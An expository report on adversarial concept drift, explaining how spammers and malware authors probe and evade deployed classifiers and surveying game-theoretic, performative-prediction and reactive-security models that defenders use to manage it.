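# Adversarial concept drift: how attackers change the data a deployed classifier sees, and how defenders manage it

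## What it means for attackers to cause drift

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule learned from labelled examples. Email providers use classifiers to stop spam, banks to stop fraud, and antivirus companies to stop malware. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the inputs a classifier receives after deployment come from the same distribution as its training examples. Concept drift is a change in those inputs over time that can make the learned rule less accurate. Much of this drift has causes unrelated to the classifier, such as the seasons or changes in customers' habits. Adversarial concept drift, or adversarial drift, is the part that attackers cause by changing their inputs to get past the deployed classifier. Because attackers respond to the classifier, the defender's choices affect which data arrive next, and the classifier that does best against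 this month's attacks may not do best over a year. A central question about adversarial drift is whether choosing classifiers only for their performance against current attacks leads to worse results in the long run.

### One filter through a full cycle

Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on last year's mail. Much of the spam in that data contained "viagra" or "click here", so the deployed filter blocks messages with those words. A spammer whose advertisements have stopped arriving opens an account with the provider, sends it variants of his text, and checks which ones reach the inbox. Submitting test inputs and seeing which are accepted, in order to learn how a classifier decides, is called probing. Here it requires only the access any customer has. After a few dozen tries, the spammer finds that "v.ia.g.ra" gets through and rewrites the whole campaign that way. Altering a malicious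 input so that the classifier accepts it as legitimate is called evasion.

More spam now reaches inboxes. The provider may take days to notice, because nobody checks each message's true label as it arrives, and the first sign is a rise in complaints. Staff label a sample of the new messages, add a step that removes stray punctuation from words, then retrain and redeploy the filter. The campaign fails, and the spammer goes back to testing messages on his test account.

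Fawcett's survey from the early 2000s, *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recounts how mail programs first filtered on subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and then on words in the body. Spammers responded by breaking up words and inserting bogus HTML tags that disappear when the message is displayed. Some filters learned to remove this clutter and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to mislead filters that use word frequencies.

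In one attack-defence cycle, attackers learn about the classifier and evade it, and the defender detects the evasion and repairs the classifier. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) treats this cycle as never-ending, as did Facebook's security engineers in an earlier account of their own system. The attacker's half is easy to automate. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a procedure that starts from one seed input, submits variations at growing distances from it, and keeps every variation the classifier accepts. It then produces attack inputs in bulk by averaging accepted points and adding small random changes. The attacker can do all this without working out the classifier's rule.

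### Which part of the distribution moves

Write x for the features that the filter extracts from a message (its words, say, and the number of links) and y for the true label, spam or legitimate. One week's mail follows a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each kind of message, p(y) is the share of mail that is spam or legitimate, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given a message's features. A classifier is trained to estimate p(y | x).

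Sometimes only p(x) changes. A user who starts a new job gets more invoices, but an invoice with given features is as likely to be genuine as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it does harm mainly when the filter had learned little about invoices.

The share of spam, p(y), can change a great deal by itself, and this changes p(y | x) even when p(x | y) stays fixed. Fawcett cites Kristian Eide, who tested filters on his own mail and found that spam made up between 32% and 90% of a day's messages within one month. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam equal the overall odds of spam multiplied by how much more often the message's features occur in spam than in legitimate mail. Going from 32% to 90% raises the overall odds from 0.47 to 9, a factor of about 19. A message whose features are equally common in both classes therefore goes from 32% to 90% likely to be spam,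 even if spammers write the same messages as before.

The link between features and labels can also change because the content of a class changes. Fawcett notes that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" became strong predictors of spam only when the "Nigerian money" fraud became widespread. This happened because scams and products change over time, independently of filters. Fawcett treats the arms race between spammers and filters as a separate cause of drift.

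Evasion seems at first to leave p(y | x) unchanged. An advertisement for pills is spam however the sender spells it, and most people who open it can recognize it as spam. In *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, lecture slides on a 2013 paper by Alex Kantchelian and colleagues, Baqazi writes the true label of an instance x as c(x), with no time index, and the probability of meeting x at time t as X_t(x). On this account, drift changes how often each instance appears but not its label.

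That is true for whole messages but not for extracted features, because many different messages share the same feature values and p(y | x) is an average over all of them. Suppose 1,000 messages a week have a certain set of feature values, and all are genuine order confirmations. Spammers discover by probing that the filter accepts those values, and they send 3,000 advertisements built to match. The probability of spam given those values rises from 0 to 3/4, although no message has changed its label. Whether evasion changes p(y | x) or only p(x) therefore depends on how much of each object the defender's features capture.

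Evasive inputs don't always resemble legitimate ones. Hardly any legitimate email contains "v.ia.g.ra", so spam that does falls in an almost empty region of feature space, where the filter had no training data and happened to accept the message. A few labelled examples will fix that, but spam with the same features as real order confirmations is much harder to filter.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

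Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish adversarial drift from other concept drift by three characteristics. First, it results only from changes to the malicious class. Second, it depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker learns about that classifier before trying to evade it. Third, the attacker aims to make the classifier fail, so a change is relevant only if it lowers the classifier's performance.

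The first mark is an idealisation, because legitimate data change too. Even the volume of Fawcett's own legitimate mail varied widely in 2002, at about 12 messages a week, give or take 6. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors evaluated over three years, starts from the observation that both harmless software and malware evolve, and that a detector decays if nobody adapts it. Some legitimate senders may even react to the filter itself, as when a shop rewords its newsletters because they keep vanishing. The idealisation matters in practice because unchanging legitimate data would give the defender a fixed reference, against which any movement is suspicious. When legitimate data also move, old examples of legitimate mail go stale, and an alarm may mean only that people have changed how they write.

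The second mark matters most. In a keynote lecture on machine learning in security, Cavallaro said that new detection systems trigger an immediate response, which shifts the dataset. If the provider had deployed a different filter, the same spammers would have sent different mail. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that the designer of a classifier has some control over the drift it will later face. But nobody can observe the mail that the other filter would have attracted. An archive of dated messages records only the mail sent under the filters actually in use, so a claim about what another design would have provoked needs a model, a simulation or an experiment.

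Some definitions are wider on the third mark. Baqazi's covers changes that make future evasion easier, as well as changes that evade the classifier immediately. For example, a spammer might send harmless messages containing an unusual phrase, hoping that the filter will learn to trust the phrase when it is next retrained. These messages don't lower the filter's accuracy when they are sent, so by Sethi and Kantardzic's criterion they are not yet adversarial drift. This report uses that narrower sense from here on, but an operator who watches only for falling accuracy will miss the preparation.

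Attacker-caused drift falls between two research traditions. Work on concept drift has mostly treated change as something that happens to the data, to be fixed by updating the model, while work on evasion has mostly studied attacks on a fixed model. This gap remains. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which tests detectors on more than a decade of Android apps, calls the interaction between drift and evasion "insufficiently characterized". *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines a detector that periodically realigns older labelled malware with newer, mostly unlabelled samples, and describes itself as the first known study of how well such a detector withstands deliberate evasion.

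### Data nullification

Some evasion requires the defender to do more than retrain. Sethi and Kantardzic, taking the idea from Kantchelian and colleagues, describe data nullification attacks, in which the attack inputs match legitimate data so closely that a classifier retrained on the same features cannot separate the two. The defender then has to find new features and collect new training data, which is slow and expensive.

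Sethi and colleagues explain it with a dataset of two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2. The legitimate training example is (1,1) and the malicious one is (0,0). The defender deploys the rule "X1 or X2", which accepts an input if either feature is 1. Three inputs now evade:

| Attack input | Rule that stops it after retraining |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | accept only if X2 = 1 |
| (0,1) | accept only if X1 = 1 |
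| (1,1) | none: the input is identical to the legitimate example |

If an attacker picks one of the three at random, the defender can recover two times out of three. The attacker's ignorance of the training data, which Sethi and colleagues call adversarial uncertainty, protects the defender here.

Retraining can delay nullification by at most two rounds, but it can't prevent it. Suppose the attacker used (1,0) and the defender switched to "X2 = 1". The classifier now accepts (0,1) and (1,1), so the attacker's next random choice has a one-half chance of being (1,1), which nullifies the data. If the attacker chooses (0,1) instead, the defender must switch to "X1 and X2", which accepts only (1,1), so the third round nullifies the data. Overall, nullification comes in the first, second or third round with a probability of one third each.

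Even the first-round figure is based on an attacker who stops at the first success. In their other paper, Sethi and Kantardzic apply the same rule to a more patient attacker, and the result is worse for the defender. This attacker finds that (1,0) and (0,1) both get through while (0,0) does not, infers that both features count in favour of an input, and submits (1,1). Further probing doesn't help against the simpler rule "X1 = 1", because changing X2 never changes the answer, so the attacker cannot tell whether the legitimate example is (1,0) or (1,1). This led Sethi and Kantardzic to propose keeping some informative features out of the deployed model, an idea they later tested by experiment.

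The argument is sound if probing is the attacker's only source of information, but spammers also receive ordinary mail, and malware authors can download popular apps. In their general treatment of adversarial machine learning, Huang, Joseph and colleagues consider separately what the attacker knows about the algorithm, the features, the training data and the input data. An attacker who already knows what legitimate inputs look like can aim at (1,1) from the start, whichever rule the defender deploys. The need for the input to do its job may still limit such an attacker, since a spam message identical to an order confirmation cannot advertise a product. Nullification is always relative to a set of features, and Fawcett expected much of the effort in spam filtering to shift from combining features to generating new ones.

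### When a defence acts, and how far ahead it looks

Proactive defence hardens the classifier before an attack, while reactive defence detects the attack and repairs the classifier afterwards. Sethi and colleagues define proactive measures as those that try to increase the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the system, and reactive measures as those that try to shorten the time between the damage and the repair.

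Defences against ordinary drift and defences against deliberate evasion do not substitute for each other. *REPLICANT* compares adversarial training, which hardens a malware detector by training it on evasive samples, with active learning, which keeps it current by having selected new samples labelled for retraining. Active learning gave the best detection on unattacked data over the three years, scoring 49.8 against 29.5 for adversarial training. But attackers with full knowledge of the detector still evaded it 98.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% under adversarial training. Simply combining the two methods left attackers with a 19.4% success rate. Only a scheme that kept retraining on both new ordinary samples and new evasive ones handled both drift and evasion well, with a detection score of 49.0 and an attack success rate of 0.6%.

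A separate distinction concerns what the defender is trying to minimise. Let L(f, D) be the loss that classifier f suffers on data D. A myopic defender in round t chooses the f that minimises L(f, D_t), the loss on present attacks. A long-horizon defender tries to minimise the total over all T rounds,

L(f_1, D_1) + L(f_2, D_2) + … + L(f_T, D_T),

knowing that D_2 depends on f_1, that D_3 depends on f_1 and f_2, and so on.

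People often merge the two distinctions. Sethi and colleagues do so to some extent when they call the usual hardening techniques myopic because they treat security as a static task. The criticism may be fair, but hardening early does not in itself make a technique short-sighted. In the two-feature example, a defender could deploy "X1 and X2" before any attack. This rule lets in one random guess in four, the lowest rate possible for a rule that accepts the legitimate example, but the first guess to get through nullifies the data. The rule "X1 = 1" lets in one guess in two but keeps X2 in reserve for telling attacks from legitimate inputs later. Both rules are proactive, but only the second lets in more attacks now to help the defender in later rounds.

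Repairs differ in the same way. After an attack with (1,0), the rules "X2 = 1" and "X1 and X2" would both block a repeat. A myopic defender has reason to prefer the tighter rule, "X1 and X2", because it also blocks (0,1) before anyone tries it. A defender who plans ahead will also consider that, under the tighter rule, the next successful attack is certain to be the unrecoverable one. The looser rule gives an even chance of another repair but lets attackers in sooner. Which rule is better depends on how the damage from an hour of evasion compares with the expense of building a new set of features, and on how much the attacker already knows.

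## Formal models of data that react to the classifier

The attacker in the two-feature example guessed at random, but a general theory has to specify what attackers want, what they know about the classifier, and what they give up to change an input. Several groups have done this with game theory since 2004. A later approach leaves out the attackers' motives and describes only how the data change when the classifier does, which lets researchers calculate how much a myopic defender loses.

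### A spam filter that anticipates the spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who both weigh gains against losses. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses units for every change to a message. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, losing one unit for each, and so will add up to 20 words to a message.

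The filter is naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold, and the spammer knows three innocent words worth −2 points each. Adding all three gets the message through, with a total penalty to the spammer of 3 units. In general, the spammer needs the lowest-penalty set of changes that lowers the score by more than the gap. Finding that set exactly is hard in the worst case, but Dalvi and colleagues quickly find a near-optimal one by rounding the scores.

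The defender can do the same calculation in reverse. For an incoming message x′, the adversary-aware filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

p_A(x′ | spam) = sum of p(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The originals include x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message just under the old threshold now looks suspicious if it is the easiest disguise for many blocked messages. The calculation can also clear a message that plain naive Bayes would block. If a spammer could easily have disguised the message, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would not have sent it in that form.

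Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. The counts below are for a filter that treats blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94 | not reported |
| added words, one unit per word | 481 | 93 |
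| added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes also blocked two legitimate messages in each case, and the adversary-aware filter blocked at most one.

The improvement is large, but the spammer in this test designed his attacks against plain naive Bayes, assuming the filter would not adjust for them, and he could not respond after it did. The filter also had his exact costs, because the experimenters generated the attacks from the same model that the filter used.

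Dalvi and colleagues then repeated the contest over many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a copy of the current filter on its outputs and attacked the copy, and the filter adjusted to that attack. When the spammer attacked by adding words, the filter's average utility alternated between two values. Words added in one round became common in spam, so they stopped helping messages get past the filter. The spammer left them out of the next round, the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email, and the spammer used them again. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but each side responded only to the other's most recent move.

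### Committing to a classifier first

A defender can choose the classifier that will do best after attackers have responded to it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the learner move first by choosing a spam filter's weights w. The second player, representing all email senders together, sees w and changes each message x to x′. The senders minimize their loss from high spam scores plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between x and x′. The learner minimizes the loss from misclassifying the changed messages plus a penalty on large weights.

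Nested problems of this kind are hard to solve even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by using the squared distance, which gives the senders' best response a simple form. Each message x moves directly against the filter's weights w, to x′ = x + τw, where τ is negative, so the learner has to track only one number, τ, per message. The move lowers the spam score by |τ| times the squared length of w, so senders gain more from moving when the weights are large. In the simplest case, where the senders' loss is the score itself, the solution is an existing type of classifier that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

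Brückner and Scheffer trained this and several rival filters on samples of 400 messages from the oldest part of four email collections, then tested them on later mail in date order. Their best version was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The gain was small on the one collection that covered only a few months, which is consistent with the game helping when the mail has had time to change. But the advantage also shrank as the training set grew. Because the mail was archived, the test shows that anticipating change helped with historical drift, but not how spammers would have responded to these filters.

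Two other comparisons suggest that the gain came mostly from assuming that senders pursue their own interests, and that the order of moves mattered little on these data. The best Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons and lost 14 against a model in which both players move at the same time. It won 48 and lost 9 against a model in which senders only try to harm the filter as much as possible.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studied a similar game, in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant responds by changing the inputs. Both know the distribution of inputs, the true labels and the cost of changing any input into any other. Contestant wants its inputs accepted at low cost, and Jury wants its decisions to match the true labels of the original inputs.

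Suppose a bank wants to accept applicants who score at least 10, and any applicant can raise the score by up to 3 points before the effort outweighs the benefit. The bank should publish a cutoff of 13, because only applicants who started at 10 or more can then pass. For a natural class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result, even if it has to learn the true labels from examples. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

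The bank's solution depends on honest applicants raising their scores too. This assumption is reasonable for loans or school admissions, but most people who send legitimate email do nothing to get past a filter. If the 13-point cutoff were a spam rule, an ordinary message with a score of 11 would stay at 11 and be blocked. A model of adversarial drift therefore has to restrict who changes their data, as Dalvi and colleagues did by allowing only spam to change. Brückner and Scheffer let legitimate senders change their messages as well, but in their solutions these senders had little reason to. At the lowest penalty for changes they report, senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and 1.4 to each legitimate one.

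### Attackers with too much freedom

A model can also go wrong by allowing attacks that no real attacker would want to make. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, criticize an earlier model in which the attacker's only goal is to evade the classifier and nothing limits the changes. Such an attacker may turn spam into an exact copy of legitimate mail, or into gibberish that happens to get a low spam score. Training a classifier against these unrealistic messages makes it worse at recognizing real spam.

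Benfield and colleagues give the example of the message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Changing it to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" gets past a simple classifier and still serves the scammer's purpose. A string of random letters evades the classifier even better, with an attacker's loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the rewording, so an attacker without limits would choose the random letters. Benfield and colleagues exclude them by requiring every altered message to stay close to its original, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction. The rewording scores 0.992 and the random letters 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would allow only the rewording. If several permitted attacks are equally good for the attacker, they assume the attacker chooses the one that harms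 the learner most.

They trained classifiers on the oldest 2,000 items in each of two collections, emails from 1993 to 2006 and Amazon reviews, and tested them year by year on later items. The models with and without the similarity limit both beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. That comparison overstates their advantage, because it uses the settings that turned out best for each year, which nobody could have known in advance. The test of consistency is more informative. Training can produce different classifiers depending on the random weights it starts from, and over 100 starting points, results varied much less with the limit than without it. The limit also improved performance, but by less than it improved consistency.

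Some of this consistency may come from changing the classifier less. The consistency test used a limit of 0.999, which stayed closest to plain logistic regression in a separate test of different limits. This limit would rule out the scammer's rewording at 0.992, although that figure comes from a smaller numerical representation of the text than the experiments used. The loosest limit, 0.9, had the worst typical performance throughout. The results support limiting the imagined attacker, but they don't show that 0.999 describes what real spammers do.

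### Stable and optimal classifiers

These models all need an explicit account of the attacker, but *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes only the resulting data. Its distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and labels that follows when the defender deploys a classifier with parameters θ, such as the weights it gives to words. D already includes the effects of attackers' goals, knowledge and limits. The framework also covers predictions that affect people in other ways, as when a bank makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower more interest.

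The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A defender who doesn't know D can keep retraining, which is called myopic defence. In each round, the defender collects the data that arise while the current classifier θ_t is deployed, then chooses as θ_{t+1} the classifier that does best on those data.

If retraining converges, it reaches a performatively stable classifier, which performs best on the data its own deployment produces, so further retraining doesn't change it. A performatively optimal classifier has the lowest performative risk, but it may not be stable, because another classifier may do better on the data the optimal one produces, although deploying that classifier would change the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, the optimal classifier is the one the defender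 would choose in the Stackelberg game. If the data respond fully in every round, the difference in performative risk between the stable and optimal classifiers is therefore what the defender loses by never anticipating that response.

Whether retraining settles depends on three constants:

- ε measures how strongly the data react. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
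- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when either the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. A high γ means that the loss has a sharply defined lowest point.

Retraining converges to a single stable classifier if

ε < γ/β

and each round then reduces the remaining distance to that classifier at least by the factor εβ/γ. To see why, suppose the deployed parameters change by 1. The data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If that is less than 1, every correction is smaller than the one before. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) still uses the same condition, written as εβ/γ < 1.

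Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition cannot be weakened in general, because retraining can fail for any ε ≥ γ/β. The loss also needs curvature, because if it is linear in θ, retraining can jump between the two ends of the allowed range forever, even if the data barely react.

When the loss changes by at most L times any change in the data, every stable classifier lies within a limited distance of every optimal one:

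distance between the stable and the optimal θ ≤ 2Lε/γ

If attackers react weakly, a defender who only retrains ends up near the best possible classifier. This is useful because finding the optimal classifier directly can be very hard. Even when retraining converges quickly, the performative risk may not have the simple bowl shape that standard optimisation methods need. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the global optimum in strategic classification as computationally intractable, and considers a local kind of optimality.

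Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with records of 18,357 loan applicants. They assumed that applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and would choose the changes that best balanced effort against a lower predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A slower method, which adjusts the classifier by one small step per round, also converged for weak reactions. None of the tested reaction strengths met the condition that guarantees this convergence, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. Because the experimenters programmed the applicants' reactions, the simulation tests the mathematics but doesn't show how real applicants behave.

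### A worked example with one feature

The difference between stable and optimal is easiest to see with a single feature. The numbers here are an illustration, not data. Suppose a filter gives weight θ to a suspicious phrase, and spammers avoid the phrase more as its weight rises. Its usefulness for recognizing spam is

z = 1 − εθ

and the filter's loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Ignoring the phrase (θ = 0) gives a loss of 0, so a negative loss means that the phrase is helping.

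For any fixed z, the best weight is θ = z. A defender who retrains therefore replaces θ with 1 − εθ each time. With ε = 0.5 and a starting weight of 1, this gives:

| Round | Weight θ | Usefulness z after spammers respond | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.188 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.688 | −0.234 |
| eventually | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.222 |

A defender who foresees the response substitutes z = 1 − εθ into the loss before choosing θ. The loss becomes (1/2 + ε)θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 0.5, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is −0.25. Retraining leads instead to θ = 1/(1 + ε), or 0.667 for the same ε.

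In round 2 the myopic defender happens to reach the optimal weight of 0.5, but then raises it to 0.75. The phrase has a usefulness of 0.75 at that point, so on the latest data the change would lower the loss from −0.25 to −0.281. After the change, spammers avoid the phrase more, and the actual loss is −0.188. The far-sighted defender keeps the weight at 0.5, even though raising it would lower the loss on the current data.

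In this example β and γ are both 1, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε is below 1. If ε is above 1, the weight swings more widely each round. With ε = 1.2, the weights run 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 and so on. The weight is negative in every second round, so the filter then treats the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. The stable weight is about 0.455, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. The far-sighted defender would choose a weight of about 0.294 and get a loss of −0.147.

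The example also shows how loose the bound on the distance can be. If weights stay between 0 and 1, then L = 1, and for ε = 0.5 the bound on the difference between the stable and optimal weights is 1, which is the whole range. The actual difference is 0.167.

The far-sighted weight is lower than the stable one here because spammers undermine whatever the filter relies on. It can be higher when a prediction helps make itself true. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flipping example, the chance of heads moves towards the prediction, and the optimal predictor relies on its feature more heavily than the stable predictor does.

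### Data that respond gradually

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given classifier produces the same data whenever the defender deploys it. This is doubtful for adversarial drift. An email provider that went back to its filter from five years ago would not get the spam of five years ago, because spammers would still have the tools and tricks they had acquired since. Attackers also need time to notice a change and rewrite their campaigns.

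Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the current distribution as well as the classifier. They extend results of Perdomo and colleagues to this setting. A simple rule of this kind keeps part of the old data in each round and replaces a share δ with data that respond fully to the present classifier. In the one-feature example, the usefulness of the phrase would then follow

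new z = (1 − δ) × old z + δ × (1 − εθ)

Retraining can be more stable when the data responds slowly. With ε = 1.2, retraining diverged when all the data responded in each round. If only half responds in each round, so that δ = 0.5, retraining from a usefulness and weight of 1 gives weights of 1, 0.4, 0.46 and 0.454, and settles near 0.455. In general, retraining converges in this example as long as δ(1 + ε) is less than 2. Attackers who would make the filter swing wildly if they all reacted at once may cause little trouble if they react slowly.

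But the weight still settles at the myopic value of 0.455 instead of the optimal 0.294. A defender watching the filter settle would not learn that a better choice existed. When attackers respond gradually, the defender also has to decide when to update, since a new rule can benefit the defender until attackers adapt to it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

To predict how attackers will respond, a defender has to know their costs. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to know the other's costs exactly, but they consider a rough guess plausible. In the one-feature example, the guess has to be within a factor of two. Suppose the true ε is 0.5 and the defender chooses the weight that would be optimal for a guessed value. This beats plain retraining only if the guess lies between 0.25 and 1. A defender who believes that spammers react four times as strongly as they do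 (a guess of 2) sets the weight at 0.2 and gets a loss of −0.16, which is worse than the −0.222 from plain retraining.

Past data don't easily show how far attackers will go in changing their messages. Benfield and colleagues note that pairs of original and altered messages would show this, but that a defender will rarely have all the earlier versions of a spam email. They suggest trying several limits on the size of the changes instead. Brückner and Scheffer tuned their models on the oldest mail, written before anyone could have responded to the filters being trained.

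Attackers may also fail to find their best response. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and instead ask how much attackers can learn about it. They give efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers and demonstrate them on spam data. Assuming full knowledge may therefore be a fair approximation for a simple filter that anyone can probe, but it exaggerates the threat to a complex filter with limited access.

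The basic version of performative prediction measures change in the classifier's parameters, but an attacker who probes the classifier can learn only how it decides. Two neural networks with very different parameters can give the same answers, and spammers who see only the answers would treat them alike. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data distribution depend on the model's predictions, which is closer to what happens when a spammer tests messages on an email account.

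*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that keeping a classifier secret can hurt the defender. Suppose applicants to the bank with a cutoff of 13 have to guess the cutoff. A deserving applicant with 10 points who believes it is 12 climbs to 12 and is rejected. If the same applicant believes it is 14, they think they can't reach it and don't try. In both cases, the bank turns away someone it wanted to accept. This harm, too, depends on honest people having to adapt. When only spammers adapt, their mistakes lead to more blocked spam, and secrecy harms only legitimate senders, such as newsletter publishers, who need to know what the filter will accept.

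The game models also treat all attackers as one, which sometimes makes no difference. If half the spammers in the one-feature example respond with ε = 0.2 and half with ε = 0.8, the phrase is as useful on average as with a single attacker at 0.5. The simplification matters more when attackers switch abruptly from one trick to another. An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as a filter that predicts with probability θ that spam will contain a certain trick, and a single spammer who uses the trick if θ is below 1/2 and drops it otherwise. No stable prediction exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If there are instead many spammers, with switching points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who use the trick falls smoothly as θ rises. The prediction θ = 1/2 is then stable, although retraining from any other value still alternates between values on either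 side of it.

A defender facing the single spammer can also get stability by randomising. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to mixtures of models. If the filter switches at random between a prediction of 1/2 and one just below it, the spammer uses the trick half the time, which makes 1/2 the best prediction for the data overall.

A large population of attackers may thus be easier to predict than one, but only if its members act separately and their number stays the same. Spammers who sell each other working templates can all switch at once. A filter that drives the least capable spammers out of business leaves a population that responds more strongly than before, which makes the defender's estimate of ε out of date. All these attackers respond only to the current classifier, whereas a more patient one might hold back a successful trick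 because using it now would train the filter to block it.

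## Theory of repeated contests between short-sighted and far-sighted defence

Performative prediction compares classifiers by how well they perform after the data have changed in response to them. In an arms race, attackers also eventually break each defence, and the defender then repairs it. The total damage depends on how long each defence lasts and how long each repair takes, and a short trial can be misleading about both.

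### Two designs over 30 and 100 days

Suppose a mail provider can choose between two spam filters. Design A uses every feature the provider has. Spammers need 30 days to get past it, but the provider then needs 20 days to develop new features. Design B holds some features in reserve. Spammers get past it in 10 days, but the provider repairs it in 1 day by adding a reserved feature. These numbers are illustrative.

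| Period | Days protected by design A | Days protected by design B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 28 |
| 100 days | 60 | 91 |

In the first 30 days, filter A never fails and filter B is down for two days. B draws level in total days of protection on day 32 and is ahead from day 34 onwards. Over 100 days, A goes through two cycles of 30 days' protection and 20 days' repair, which gives 60 days of protection. B goes through nine cycles of 10 days' protection and one day's repair, then has one further day of protection, for a total of 91. A provider who tried both filters for a month would choose A, which is the worse choice for any period longer than about five weeks.

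If a filter resists for R days and takes F days to repair, its long-run share of protected days is

R / (R + F)

This gives 60% for A and 91% for B. Only the ratio of R to F matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the resistance time. If the times vary from cycle to cycle, the formula still works with their averages, as long as they don't drift up or down.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the ranking, including damage that doesn't depend on how long a breach lasts, such as the effort of handling it or the loss of customers. This fixed damage counts against B because B is breached more often. If it equals more than about 4.4 unprotected days per breach, A is better in the long run.

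B's reserve features can also run out, and the provider then needs 20 days to develop new ones, as with A. With only two features in reserve, B gives three periods of protection, along with two short repairs and one long one. That makes 30 protected days out of 52, or 58%, which is slightly worse than A. With three in reserve, the share rises to 63%. B therefore does better than A only if the provider can make enough quick repairs before spammers force a slow one.

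Finally, the formula holds R and F constant however much the attackers learn. B could lose a lot of resistance before it became worse than A, since even 1.5 days of resistance and a 1-day repair give 60%. But the provider cannot use the formula to predict whether spammers will get faster or change their plans because they expect a quick repair.

### Learning from attacks instead of predicting them

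Design B relies on reacting well. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a reactive defence can do almost as well as the best fixed defence planned in advance, although many security specialists regard it as short-sighted. Their model concerns a company's security budget rather than a classifier, but a filter's operator also has to divide limited effort among many possible routes of attack.

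The model represents the company's systems as a network. Each point is a situation, such as an attacker controlling the web server, and each link is a step an attacker can take from one situation to another. An attack is a path through the network, and the attacker collects a reward at every point on the path. The defender divides a fixed budget among the links. Using a link costs the attacker the amount the defender spent on it, divided by the link's attack surface w, which is larger for links that are harder to defend.

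In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which links the attacker used. The defender doesn't know the rewards, and learns that a link exists only when someone attacks through it.

Barth and colleagues have the defender give every known link a weight and divide the budget in proportion to the weights. Each attack through a link multiplies its weight by (1/β) to the power 1/w, where β is between 0 and 1. Links with a smaller w, which need less of the budget to defend, therefore gain proportionally more weight from each attack. The defender reacts strongly to a single attack when β is near 0 and more slowly as β approaches 1.

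An example with two links shows why the speed of adjustment matters. Suppose each link has w = 1 and the defender has 1 unit to spend. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the link attacked last, the other link is undefended, and an attacker who alternates between them pays nothing. With a fixed, equal split, every attack would cost the attacker 0.5. Under the gradual rule with β = 0.8, an attack raises the link's share from 0.5 to 0.556 and leaves 0.444 on the other. The alternating attacker therefore pays 0.5 and 0.444 in turn, an average of 0.472.

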